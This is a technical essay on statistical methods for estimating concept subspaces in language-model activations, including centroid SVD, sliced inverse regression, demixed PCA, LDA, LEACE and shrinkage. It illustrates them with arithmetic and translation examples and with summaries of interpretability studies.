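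Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, found that a few principal components of the activations can strongly affect a model's answer. They gave six models, including GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, prompts with five solved examples of a task, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, and one unsolved example. The activations had roughly 5,000 dimensions, but 30 principal components accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance. They then picked the three components in which a linear formula best predicted the answer's coordinate, and changed the last token's activation along those three. This changed the answer in 96 to 100% of trials in three of the four models tested this way. An equally large change along the three components the formula predicted worst changed the answer in 1 to 25% of trials.

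Large components can therefore matter to a model's output. But Lee and Vijayan pooled activations from all tokens and all layers, so some of the variance must come from differences between kinds of token and between layers. Those differences disappear when every activation comes from the equals sign at one layer. Lee and Vijayan also relied on a form of labelling, since they needed to know which tokens were queries and answers to pick the three useful components out of thirty. A high share of variance is weak evidence that a component represents a given concept. In the worked example, one component had 94% of the variance and contained no information about y.

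PCA does well when the concept is one of the main things that vary. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, translated mathematics problems from English into ten other languages and looked for directions that represent the language. One of their methods is essentially the centroid SVD, with eleven language means and so at most ten directions. At the layer where the centroid method did worst, they measured how much of the squared length of the difference between the activations for two translations of a problem lay inside each subspace. Ten centroid directions captured 24.0% in one model and 32.8% in another, while ten unlabelled principal components captured 26.5% and 34.6%. In the other two models, the centroids captured more.

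This isn't surprising for a dataset made of translations, where language accounts for much of what differs between prompts. In arithmetic problems that share one prompt, however, the answer digit is only one source of variation, alongside the size of the answer, both operands and every other digit. An experimenter can find out which case applies by computing both subspaces, which is very fast once the activations are stored.

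### What the centroids miss

Grouping by value can also miss a coordinate that encodes the concept. Suppose that a coordinate x is 0 whenever y = 0, and is either −2 or +2, with equal chance, whenever y = 1. The two groups never overlap, so x determines y. But both centroids are 0, so the between-value variance is zero and the centroid SVD does not detect x.

If the two values of y are equally common, the total variance of x is 2. The concept changes how far the activations spread but not their mean, so all of this variance is in the second term of the law of total covariance, which averages the two groups' variances, 0 and 4.

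This could easily happen in arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues test several concepts, including the absolute difference between the two numbers, which is 6 for both 23 + 17 and 17 + 23. If a model stored the signed difference along a line, the first problem would be at +6 and the second at −6. Every problem has a mirror image, so the centroid for each absolute difference would be at zero on that line. Grouping by the signed difference would find the line, which grouping by the absolute difference would miss.

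Centroids also depend on the problems used to compute them. Punglia and colleagues estimated their language directions on one set of mathematics problems, removed them from the activations for another set, and trained a new classifier on what was left. The classifier still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Removing all the centroid differences would have made the eleven language means identical on the original problems. On new problems, the means are probably slightly different, and the differences that remained after the removal were enough for the classifier to identify the language.

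### Sliced inverse regression

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. Their setting was a regression in which the outcome y depends on many measurements x, but only through a few combinations of them:

y = f(u₁·x, …, uₚ·x, noise)

The function f is unknown, and the goal is to find the span of u₁ to uₚ. In a survey of such methods, Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, trace them to a 1991 paper by Li, which introduced sliced inverse regression. Ordinary regression predicts y from x. Li's method works backwards and follows how the mean of x changes with y:

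1. Standardise x, so that its covariance is the identity matrix.
2. Cut the range of y into slices and average the standardised x in each slice.
3. Apply PCA to these averages, weighting each by the share of examples in its slice.
4. Convert the leading directions back to the original coordinates.

When y has only a few possible values, as a digit does, each value is its own slice, and steps 2 and 3 are the same as the centroid SVD. The methods differ because Kumar and colleagues compute their subspace without the standardisation, which is a form of whitening.

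Unlike the plain centroid SVD, Li's method is guaranteed to find directions inside the span of u₁ to uₚ if x satisfies a linearity condition. The condition is that if you know u₁·x to uₚ·x, your best prediction of any other linear combination of x's coordinates is a linear function of those values. Data with an elliptical distribution, such as a normal distribution, meet the condition. Ghojogh and colleagues note that it often holds approximately in high dimensions, because most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to normal. Activations with a few extreme coordinates, on problems built from whole digits, may not satisfy it as closely, so it seems wise to treat the guarantee as a rough guide.

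Slicing also suggests a way to keep rare values. The minimum of 30 examples removes the smallest and largest sums. If the experimenter groups the sums into bands of ten instead, even the band with the fewest pairs of numbers, 190 to 198, has 45, so no sums have to be removed. According to *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007), Li's simulations suggested that the results don't depend much on the number of slices. For sums, though, averaging over the units digits in each band removes any pattern that repeats every ten, so bands would show how a model represents the size of a sum but not its last digit.

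Sliced inverse regression has the same limitation as the centroids. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* states that the method fails when y is a symmetric function of the relevant combinations of x. The coordinate with values −2, 0 and 2 is an example, since −2 and +2 lead to the same y.

### Sliced average variance estimation

The remedy is to compare the spread of the groups as well as their means. Cook and Weisberg proposed this in 1991, as *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency* (2014) recounts, under the name of sliced average variance estimation. Standardise x as before, and let Sᵥ be the covariance among the examples with value v. If the concept has no connection with some direction, the variance along it is 1 in every group, just as it is overall. Any departure of Sᵥ from the identity matrix I is therefore a sign of the concept.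 The method takes the leading eigenvectors of

M = Σᵥ (Nᵥ/N)(I − Sᵥ)²

I − Sᵥ must be squared before averaging, because otherwise a group with too much spread would cancel one with too little. For standardised data, the law of total covariance gives I = Cov(E[x|y]) + E[Cov(x|y)], as *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) points out. Without the square, the average would therefore be the between-value covariance, and the method would reduce to sliced inverse regression.

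In the example, dividing x by its standard deviation, √2, gives it a variance of 0 when y = 0 and 2 when y = 1. These variances differ from 1 by −1 and +1. The centroids reflect the average of these differences, which cancel to 0, but the average of their squares is 1. For a coordinate of pure noise, both averages are 0.

The method also finds ordinary differences in means. In the three-coordinate example, the standardised x₂ has a variance of 0.2 within each value of y, so it scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The other two coordinates score 0.

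The main drawback of sliced average variance estimation is that it needs more data, because a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct numbers to estimate, compared with 4,096 for a centroid. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* reports that the method does poorly compared with sliced inverse regression when examples are few, and *Sliced Average Variance Estimation for Multivariate Time Series* (2018) adds that it needs more examples in each slice and is more sensitive to the number of slices. It also requires a second condition on the data, roughly that they follow a normal distribution.

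With raw activations, even a thousand examples of one answer digit leave 3,097 directions in which the estimated variance is exactly zero. I − Sᵥ equals 1 in those directions, just as it does for the perfect concept in the example, so the method would report thousands of directions that only reflect the lack of data.

One solution is to reduce the activations to perhaps 50 coordinates first, but using PCA for this may discard the concept, for the reasons given above. *Sliced Average Variance Estimation for Multivariate Time Series* describes another, which is to run sliced inverse regression first and then use the variance method to search for the directions it missed. Kumar and colleagues estimate the covariance for each value, but only inside the subspace that the centroids found. This measures how noisy the activations are for each value but can't reveal a direction that the centroids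 missed.

For arithmetic, a finer label is usually the easier solution. Splitting the absolute difference of 6 into +6 and −6 turns a difference in spread into a difference in means, which the ordinary centroid SVD can find. This needs no extra data, but it requires a good guess about which variable the model might store.

A finer label can also help where the variance method fails. In the Othello experiment, the model apparently represented stones as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white. Suppose that "mine" is +2 and "yours" is −2 along some direction. Black stones are then at +2 on black's turn and −2 on white's, and white stones are the reverse. If both turns are equally common, the two colours have the same mean and the same spread along this direction. The experimenter can tell them apart only by also taking into account whose turn it is.

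## Holding other variables fixed

Grouping by one variable also picks up every other variable whose average differs between the groups. Unlike sampling error, this problem doesn't shrink with more data, because the difference between the groups is real, but partly due to those other variables.

### Why the carry's centroids contain the digits

Take the units carry in addition. There are 100 pairs of units digits, and 45 of them carry. A first digit of 0 never carries, 1 carries only when the second digit is 9, and in general a first digit of a carries with a of the ten possible second digits. Problems with a carry therefore tend to have larger digits:

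mean first digit with a carry = (1×1 + 2×2 + … + 9×9)/45 = 285/45 ≈ 6.33

mean first digit without a carry = (450 − 285)/55 = 3.0

Here 450 is the sum of the first digit over all 100 pairs. The second digit has the same two means.

Suppose a model stores the first digit along a direction u and the second along a direction w, one unit of length per step, and doesn't compute the carry. The two carry centroids still differ, by 3.33u + 3.33w, and the difference would correctly count as significant in a permutation test. If the model does add a carry direction, of length 1 and perpendicular to the other two, that direction makes up only 4% of the squared length of the centroid difference (1 out of 3.33² + 3.33² + 1 ≈ 23.2). The estimated direction is then 78° away from the carry direction.

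The leak doesn't depend on the digits lying along a line. If they are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each digit still separates the carry centroids by 0.65.

Let g(z) be what the model stores for another variable z. The centroid for value v of the concept contains the average of g(z) over the problems with that value, so differences between centroids partly reflect z unless this average is the same for every v. The average is the same if z and the concept are independent.

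It isn't always obvious which variables are independent. When two numbers are added, the units digit of the answer is independent of the first number's units digit, because for any first digit, the ten possible second digits give ten different answer digits. The same holds for the second number's units digit, so neither operand digit, stored separately, leaks into the answer digit's centroids. The carry does leak, because nine of the ten digit pairs whose sum ends in 0 produce a carry and none of the pairs whose sum ends in 9 do. In multiplication the operand digits leak as well, since a product can end in 1 only if both digits are odd.

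### Balancing the design

The simplest remedy is to compute a separate centroid for each combination of the concept's value v and the other variable's value z, and then average these with equal weights:

balanced centroid of v = (1/K) Σ_z μ(v, z)

where K is the number of values of z. Every value of the concept now has the same mix of z. This also corrects the imbalance between carries and tens digits that can arise from keeping only correct answers.

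*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) gives a toy example of how imbalanced data can create a correlation. Two variables with two values each affect two coordinates. With ten data points for each combination of values, the coordinates are uncorrelated. With ten for two of the combinations and a hundred for the other two, the correlation is 0.8, although the underlying effects are the same.

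Equal weights make the centroids noisier, because small groups count as much as large ones. If one combination has 900 examples and another has 100, their equally weighted average is as noisy as an average of 360 examples. Discarding examples until both groups have 100 would be worse, because it leaves only 200. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, a brain-imaging study, compares discarding with regression and with repeating examples from the smaller group. Repeating examples until the groups are the same size gives the same centroids as equal weights.

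Balancing needs examples of every combination, but some combinations don't exist. A first digit of 0 never produces a carry, so an experimenter who balances the carry over the first digit has to drop 0. Balancing also makes the second digit's leak larger. With a first digit of 3, the second digit is 7, 8 or 9 when there is a carry (mean 8) and 0 to 6 when there isn't (mean 3). The gap between these means is 5 for every first digit from 1 to 9, up from 3.33 without balancing.

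Balancing over both digits at once is impossible because fixing both digits also fixes the carry, leaving nothing to compare or decompose.

### What is left of the carry

There is still something to look for, which is an effect of the two digits together that isn't the sum of their separate effects. Take four problems that differ only in their units digits, and combine their activations like this:

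x(3, 7) − x(3, 6) − x(2, 7) + x(2, 6)

Anything the model stores for the first digit alone or the second digit alone cancels. Only 3 + 7 produces a carry, so a carry direction would remain. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction.

Kobak and colleagues' method, demixed PCA, separates interactions from the effects of single variables in a systematic way. Write m for the overall mean activation, m(a) for the mean over problems with first digit a, m(b) for the mean over problems with second digit b, and m(a, b) for the mean over problems with both. Then

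x − m = [m(a) − m] + [m(b) − m] + [m(a, b) − m(a) − m(b) + m] + [x − m(a, b)]

The brackets contain the effect of the first digit, the effect of the second, their interaction, and everything else. If the data are balanced, these parts are uncorrelated and the covariance splits in the same way:

C = C₁ + C₂ + C₁₂ + C_rest

With ten values per digit, C₁ and C₂ have rank at most 9 each and C₁₂ has rank at most 81.

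Demixed PCA then looks for a few directions for each part. Let X be the matrix of centred activations, here with one column per example, and X_φ the same matrix with every activation replaced by one of the parts above. The method minimises

‖X_φ − F D X‖²

where D reduces each activation to a few numbers and F expands those numbers back to full size. Using two matrices instead of one lets the method read a variable along one direction and reconstruct it along another, which helps when the variable's own direction also contains a lot of unrelated variance. The solution takes an ordinary least-squares regression followed by PCA.

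Kobak and colleagues developed demixed PCA for recordings from animal brains, where single neurons often respond to several variables. In recordings of 832 neurons from monkeys comparing two vibrations, the demixed components explained almost as much variance as ordinary principal components, and each depended mostly on one variable.

Another of their datasets closely parallels the carry. Monkeys saw a square, then a second one in either the same place or the opposite one. The analysis found strong interactions between the first square's position and whether the two matched, which Kobak and colleagues describe as "stimulus components in disguise". The first position and the match together determine the second position, so neurons' responses to the second position show up as an interaction. Likewise, the two units digits determine the carry and the answer digit, so both show up as interactions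 between the digits.

Removing the separate effects of the two digits leaves exactly a third of the carry's variance. Over the 100 digit pairs, the carry has a variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The first digit's effect accounts for 0.0825 of that, the second digit's effect for another 0.0825, and their interaction for the remaining 0.0825.

Even that third isn't specific to the carry. If c is the carry and d the answer's units digit, then a + b = 10c + d, and therefore

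c = (a + b − d)/10

Removing the separate effects of a and b from the carry leaves its interaction part, 0.45 − d/10, where d is the answer digit. For example, this equals 0.45 for both 3 + 7, which carries, and 0 + 0, which doesn't, because both sums end in 0. If an experimenter finds a direction that follows this pattern, they can't tell from the units digits alone whether the model stores the carry there or just the size of the answer digit. They need other evidence, such as an intervention.

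Demixed PCA is also limited in practice because it needs discrete variables and data for every combination of their values. The number of parts roughly doubles with each added variable, so the four digits in a two-digit addition give 15 parts. The method does carry over to language models. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) applies it to 1,536-dimensional text embeddings to separate a story's progression through time from its type. The study first divides every narrative into ten equal time bins to balance the data.

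### Varying one factor at a time

Experimenters who can generate their own inputs can change one variable while holding the others fixed. To study the first number's units digit, for example, they can run 20 + 17, 21 + 17 and so on up to 29 + 17, then subtract the average of these ten activations from each. They repeat this with other values of the fixed variables and run PCA on all the centred activations together to find the directions in which the activations vary with the digit.

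Subtracting the average for a fixed second digit leaves m(a, b) − m(b), which is the effect of the first digit plus the interaction. The pooled covariance is therefore C₁ + C₁₂, while balanced centroids give only C₁. In arithmetic, the first digit's subspace would include directions for the carry and the answer digit, because these change with the first digit. The second digit's subspace would include them too, so the two subspaces would overlap even if the model represented the two digits in separate subspaces.

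The procedure works well when the variables don't interact. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested it on small transformers trained on data built from five known factors. Each factor was a random process that emitted its own stream of symbols. At each step, the researchers merged the five symbols into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so the model had no explicit indication that there were five factors.

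To predict the next token, a model has to track the likely state of each of the five processes. Each process has three possible states, and since their probabilities must add up to 1, tracking one process takes two dimensions. Tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. By the same measure, the separate code would need 10 dimensions and the joint code would need 135. The main model had only 120 coordinates, too few for the full joint code, but models with up to 480 coordinates gave similar results.

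Shai and colleagues then held four of the five factors fixed at a time and found a subspace for the one that varied. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, compared with 12 when the subspaces were pooled, so they overlapped little. Before training, the sum was far larger than the pooled count.

They also replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, which makes the factors depend on each other, so representing them separately becomes less accurate. Even with half the tokens replaced, the models first settled on about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps, and only later expanded. This suggests that transformers tend to give separate variables separate subspaces, at least early in training. It's weaker evidence about a large pretrained model doing arithmetic, where the interesting variables are functions of each other and nobody can vary them one at a time.

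### Matched sets: the same problem in eleven languages

Subtracting the mean of a matched set also works on data that weren't generated factor by factor. Punglia and colleagues did this with their translated mathematics problems, as an alternative to the SVD of the language means. In this within-problem method, they averaged the activations of each problem's eleven versions, subtracted that average from each version's activations, rescaled the remainders to length 1 and ran PCA on them.

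They fitted both on 7,500 problems from one dataset and tested them on 250 from another. The table shows how much of the difference between two translations fell inside ten directions, again by squared length and at the layer where the language means did worst:

| Model | Language means | Within-problem differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 24.0% | 29.6% |
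| GLM-Z1-9B | 32.8% | 39.5% |

The within-problem method beat both the language means and ten unlabelled principal components in all four models. The language means beat the principal components in only two.

However, removing a confound can't explain the within-problem method's advantage. Every problem appears in every language, so the design is already balanced, and subtracting each problem's average leaves the differences between the language means unchanged. The method can gain from the interaction, meaning the ways translation changes one problem's activation differently from another's. The test also somewhat favors this method, since it finds directions in which translations of a problem differ and the test measures the same kind of difference.

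On held-out problems from the first dataset, at one layer of Qwen2.5, the within-problem method captured 47.9% with ten directions, 56.5% with twenty and 74.0% with a hundred. Random subspaces of the same sizes captured 0.3%, 0.6% and 2.8%, so they are easy to beat. The unlabelled components are a much harder comparison.

In a second test, Punglia and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the language from unedited activations, then removed ten directions and tested the classifier again without retraining it. Removing the language-mean directions cut its accuracy from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, and removing ten unlabelled principal components cut it about as much, to between 19% and 36%. Neither removal had much effect on R1-Distill's classifier. Removing ten random directions didn't lower accuracy. So this test, like the first, doesn't show that the language-mean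 directions are specific to language.

Matching also holds fixed only what the versions share. A translation changes the wording and the number of tokens as well as the language, so Punglia and colleagues refer to "language-associated variation" rather than pure language.

### Regressing the other variables out

Regression can handle data that are unbalanced or lack some combinations. Put the other variables in a matrix Z, with one row per problem, and subtract from the activations X (again one row per problem) whatever Z predicts:

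X̃ = X − Zβ, with β = Z⁺X

Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, so β contains the ordinary least-squares weights. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* uses this formula to remove the effects of age, head motion and similar variables from brain scans. One version fits the weights separately within each training set, so the correction uses no information about the test examples.

How Z encodes the variables determines which of their effects it removes. A single column with the digit's value from 0 to 9 removes only a linear effect, so most of a circular arrangement would survive. Ten columns per digit, each marking one value with a 1, remove any separate effect of that digit. Again, only the interaction remains for the carry, and the difference between the carry's centroids shrinks to a third of what the carry itself contributed, making it more sensitive to noise.

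Regression can also remove the concept being studied. In multiplication, the units partial product determines the answer digit. If Z has a column for each of the 37 partial products, the residual activations average zero within every partial product, and therefore within every answer digit. The answer digit's subspace would vanish however the model stored it. The same would happen with any variable that determines the concept, if Z had a column for each of its values. Kumar and colleagues use a different control, in which they remove the subspaces of related concepts only after fitting a shape.

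Researchers can also fit all the variables at once. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of work on neural populations, describes models in which each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of task variables. It notes that, unlike demixed PCA, these models give directions that don't fully divide the variance among the variables and their interactions. For factors that depend on each other and so can't vary one at a time, Shai and colleagues reverse the regression, predicting all the factors together from the activations. They take the span of each factor's coefficients as its subspace. The directions in this subspace are for reading the factor out, and can differ from the directions in which the factor moves the activations.

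### Measuring how much two subspaces overlap

After any of these corrections, the concept's subspace may still share directions with those of related variables, which is worth checking. Comparing dimensions, as with the 14 and 12 above, is only a rough check. For example, two lines 10° apart span a plane, so their dimensions sum to the dimension of their span even though the lines nearly coincide.

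Principal angles compare two subspaces more precisely. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of these angles.

If the columns of A are (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), and the columns of B are the first two coordinate vectors, then AᵀB has rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), with singular values 1 and 0. The planes spanned by the columns of A and B therefore share the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and are otherwise at right angles.

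Two common ways to reduce the angles to one number are to take the smallest angle or the average squared cosine. Here the smallest angle is 0°, which suggests complete overlap, while the average squared cosine is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which suggests half. The smallest angle is better for detecting any shared direction, and the average is better for judging how much of the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one.

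Shai and colleagues used the average, which fell markedly over training for all ten pairs of factors, but only when they compared the first two principal components of each factor. This fits the theory, in which each factor needs two dimensions.

Either number should be compared with the overlap between random subspaces. For random subspaces of a D-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is about the larger of the two ranks divided by D. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) compared two-dimensional subspaces for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing harmful requests and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. They built each subspace from pairs of prompts containing the same request, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse. Random subspaces overlapped by about 0.0005, while the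 refusal subspaces overlapped on average by 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B.

Sharma and colleagues measured those overlaps after removing two directions related to the general decision to refuse or comply. The overlaps were higher before the removal because every pair contained the same decision. In arithmetic, the size of the answer could similarly make many unrelated concepts look alike.

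Kumar and colleagues measured overlap by the smallest angle between two concepts' subspaces. For comparison, they drew 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same ranks and found the angle that only 5% of the pairs fell below. They counted two concepts as overlapping if their angle was more than 10° below that cutoff, with a correction for testing many pairs. For two nine-dimensional subspaces, the typical rank in their data, the smallest angle between random subspaces is usually about 85°, so the threshold is roughly 74°. This threshold isn't demanding, because a vector at 74° to another has less than 8% of its squared length along it.

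| Model | Overlapping pairs, addition | Overlapping pairs, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 81% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 91% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82% | 91% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute this "in part" to related concepts being functions of the same digits, but don't say how large that part is. Their list of addition concepts allows a rough estimate. Over all 10,000 additions, 47 of the 51 concepts have at least two values with enough problems, giving 1,081 pairs of concepts. In about 250 of these pairs, the two labels are independent, as with the tens digit and units digit of one number. In the other 77% or so, knowing one label gives information about the other, and the centroids can overlap for the same reason that the carry's centroids contain the digits.

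Even independent labels can produce an overlap through a third variable. The units digits of the two numbers are independent, but increasing either one raises the sum. If the model stores the sum along some direction, the centroids for both digits will shift along it. In multiplication, keeping only single-token answers makes the two numbers dependent on each other. Nearly every pair of concepts is therefore related to some extent, which is consistent with the higher rates.

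Shared digits could therefore produce most, and perhaps all, of the overlap without the model mixing its concepts in any deeper way. But they may not, because a weak relationship between two concepts may not bring their subspaces within 74° of each other. Separate overlap rates for related and independent pairs would give a better idea of how much shared digits contribute.

The random baseline probably inflates the rates too. It draws directions from all 4,096 dimensions, but activations for near-identical prompts vary mostly in far fewer. Two random nine-dimensional subspaces would typically come within about 72° of each other if both lay in the same 300 dimensions, and within about 59° if both lay in the same 100. Either pair would count as overlapping. A fairer test would draw the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

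You also can't tell from the angles whether the shared directions contain usable information about the other variable. Naowarat and colleagues test this by using classifiers to predict the second concept, first from inside the first concept's subspace and then from what remains outside it. If the concepts are well separated, the error rate should be high inside the subspace and low outside it. In the speech model HuBERT, they found subspaces for speech sounds that were largely free of information about who was speaking.

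They caution that no subspace can pass if the concepts themselves are entangled, as the carry and the first digit are. Someone who knows only whether a problem carries can guess the first digit correctly 19% of the time, by saying 9 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, compared with 10% by chance. Even a perfect carry subspace would allow 19% accuracy, so that is the right baseline for it, rather than 10%.

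## Choosing between plain and whitened estimators

The centroid SVD uses only the positions of the centroids, not how much activations vary around them, so a noisy nuisance variable can tilt the subspace it finds. Several other methods use the same centroids but correct for this variation. They can return quite different subspaces for the same concept, and the best choice depends on whether the experimenter wants to read, remove or change the concept.

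### Five estimators

Let S_w be the within-value covariance, S_b the between-value covariance, and S their sum, the total covariance. Turn the matrix C of weighted, centred centroids on its side, so that Cᵀ has one column per value. The estimators with a closed formula all take the SVD of

A Cᵀ

and differ mainly in the matrix A. For the centroid SVD, A is the identity matrix.

The cross-covariance SVD keeps the same A but weights the centroids differently. It usually starts from one-hot labels, with one column of 0s and 1s per value. The covariance of the activation x with column v is E[x zᵥ] − E[x]E[zᵥ], which works out as

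Cov(x, zᵥ) = (Nᵥ/N)(μᵥ − μ)

This is the same centroid, weighted by Nᵥ/N instead of its square root. The two methods find the same subspace if they keep every direction, but they may rank the directions differently. In multiplication, 27 pairs of units digits give a product ending in 0 and only 4 give one ending in 1, so the centroid for 0 has 2.6 times the weight of the centroid for 1 in the centroid SVD and 6.75 times in the cross-covariance. If the label is a single number from 0 to 9, the cross-covariance has only one column and can give only one direction, but a circle needs two.

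Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions v with a large ratio of between-value to within-value variance:

vᵀS_b v / vᵀS_w v

The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of S_w⁻¹S_b. Equivalently, we can set A = S_w^(−1/2), take the SVD, and multiply the left singular vectors by A again. Multiplying by A is a form of whitening that makes the within-value variance 1 in every direction. Feucht describes three ways to compute a whitening matrix, and all give the same LDA subspace because the matrices differ only by a rotation. With two values, LDA gives the single direction S_w⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that no other score separates the two groups better if both are normally distributed with the same covariance.

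LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is designed to remove a concept. It whitens with the total covariance, so A = S^(−1/2), and uses the cross-covariance in place of Cᵀ. A logistic-regression probe is a classifier trained to predict the label from a weighted sum of the coordinates, and its weight vectors span the subspace. These weights have no closed formula, but training the probe with squared error instead would give S⁻¹Cov(x, z), so probes behave much like the whitened methods.

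| Estimator | What it decomposes | What it optimises | What it guarantees on the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid SVD | Cᵀ | Between-value variance captured | Removing all its directions makes the centroids equal |
| Cross-covariance SVD | Cov(x, z) | Squared covariance with the labels | Same as the centroid SVD |
| LDA | S_w^(−1/2) Cᵀ | Ratio of between-value to within-value variance | Best reading, if all groups are normal with one covariance |
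| LEACE | S^(−1/2) Cov(x, z) | Smallest change that makes the centroids equal | No linear classifier beats a constant guess after removal |
| Logistic-regression probe | Trained weights | Prediction of the label | Nothing about what lies outside the subspace |

### What whitening corrects and what it costs

In the three-coordinate example with 50 examples per value, a typical estimate of the difference between the centroids is (2.0, 4, 0.2) instead of (0, 4, 0), which tilts it 27° towards the nuisance x₁. Multiplying by S_w⁻¹ divides the first coordinate by its within-value variance, 101, and leaves the others alone:

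(2.0, 4, 0.2) → (0.02, 4, 0.2)

The tilt towards x₁ falls to about 0.3°. A tilt of about 3° towards x₃ remains because x₃ is no noisier than x₂. This calculation uses the true S_w, and estimating it from the same 100 examples typically adds about 0.6°.

The covariance S_w is much harder to estimate in a real model. With GPT-J's 2,751 correct multiplications and ten answer digits, the estimated S_w has rank at most 2,741. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 1,355 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the estimated S_w has no inverse.

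When there are more examples than coordinates, the estimated covariance can be inverted, but the inverse magnifies noise. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 10,000 examples still range from about 0.13 to 2.7, so the inverse stretches some directions almost eightfold when it should leave them unchanged. For two digits with 1,000 examples each and centroids 4 apart, the plain estimate was about 36° off and the whitened estimate about 51° off, in a case where whitening had nothing to correct. Whitening multiplies the cosine between the estimate and the true direction by roughly √(1 − d/N), where d is the number of coordinates and N the number of examples, so it loses the most accuracy when N is barely larger than d.

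The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance K with a covariance that is the same in every direction:

K_α = (1 − α)K + α t I, with t = tr(K)/d

The trace, tr(K), is the sum of the diagonal entries, so t is the average variance of a coordinate. Shrinkage raises the small eigenvalues and lowers the large ones. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary LDA, and α = 1 gives the plain difference between the centroids. In the three-coordinate example, the tilt towards x₁ is 0.3° for α = 0, 1.3° for α = 0.1, 7° for α = 0.5 and 27° for α = 1.

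Two common rules choose α from the data. The rule that Ledoit and Wolf published in 2004 is

α = min(1, Σₙ‖xₙxₙᵀ − K‖² / (N²‖K − tI‖²))

where the xₙ are the centred activations and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator, divided by N², estimates the sampling error in K. The denominator measures how far K is from being the same in every direction. Oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS), published by Chen and colleagues in 2010, assumes normal data and uses

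α = min(1, [(1 − 2/d) tr(K²) + tr(K)²] / [(N + 1 − 2/d)(tr(K²) − tr(K)²/d)])

For the three-coordinate example with 100 examples, OAS gives an α of about 0.02 and a tilt of about 0.5°.

Kumar and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by running the plain centroid SVD first and LDA only inside the small subspace it finds. With thousands of examples and typically nine dimensions, the covariance is easy to invert. They use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage only when there are fewer than ten examples per dimension, and otherwise add a tiny constant to the covariance's diagonal. As a check, they repeat LDA in all 4,096 dimensions with OAS and compare the leading directions, but they don't interpret the eigenvalues from this run because sampling noise inflates them.

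The drawback is that LDA can't correct the subspace it starts from. In the three-coordinate example, the centroid SVD returns one tilted direction. LDA restricted to that direction can't select a different one, so the 27° error would remain.

### Reading a concept and moving it

In that example, the direction that best reads the concept is also the direction in which the concept moves the activation. The two directions differ when noise is correlated across coordinates. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with examples from brain recording. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal plus a heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to read the signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, so the second gets as much weight as the first even though it contains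 none of the signal.

Their next example has two groups with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and a within-group covariance with rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Only x₁ differs between the groups. But LDA gives the direction

S_w⁻¹(3, 0) ∝ (1, 2)

with twice as much weight on x₂, because x₂ helps to cancel the noise in x₁. The correlation with the group label is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone and 0.92 for the LDA combination. In terms of accuracy, that works out at about 93% for x₁ alone and 99% for the combination. The centroid subspace here is just the x₁ axis, so running LDA inside it, as in the two-step method, would lose this benefit.

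Haufe and colleagues call (1, 2) a filter and (1, 0) a pattern. These are a reading direction and a direction of change. If the columns of F are the reading directions and ŝ = Fᵀx are the readings, then the directions of change are the columns of

S F Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

For one direction f, this is proportional to Sf. Applied to (1, 2), it gives a multiple of (1, 0), the direction of the difference between the means.

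LDA or a probe is a sensible choice for reading a concept, with shrinkage if examples are few. For changing a concept, moving the activation along the difference between centroids is usually better. In the example, adding (3, 0) moves an activation from one group to the other. Getting the same change in LDA score by moving along the LDA direction, (1, 2), requires adding (0.6, 1.2). That shifts x₂ by about three standard deviations, so the model would receive an activation unlike those it normally produces.

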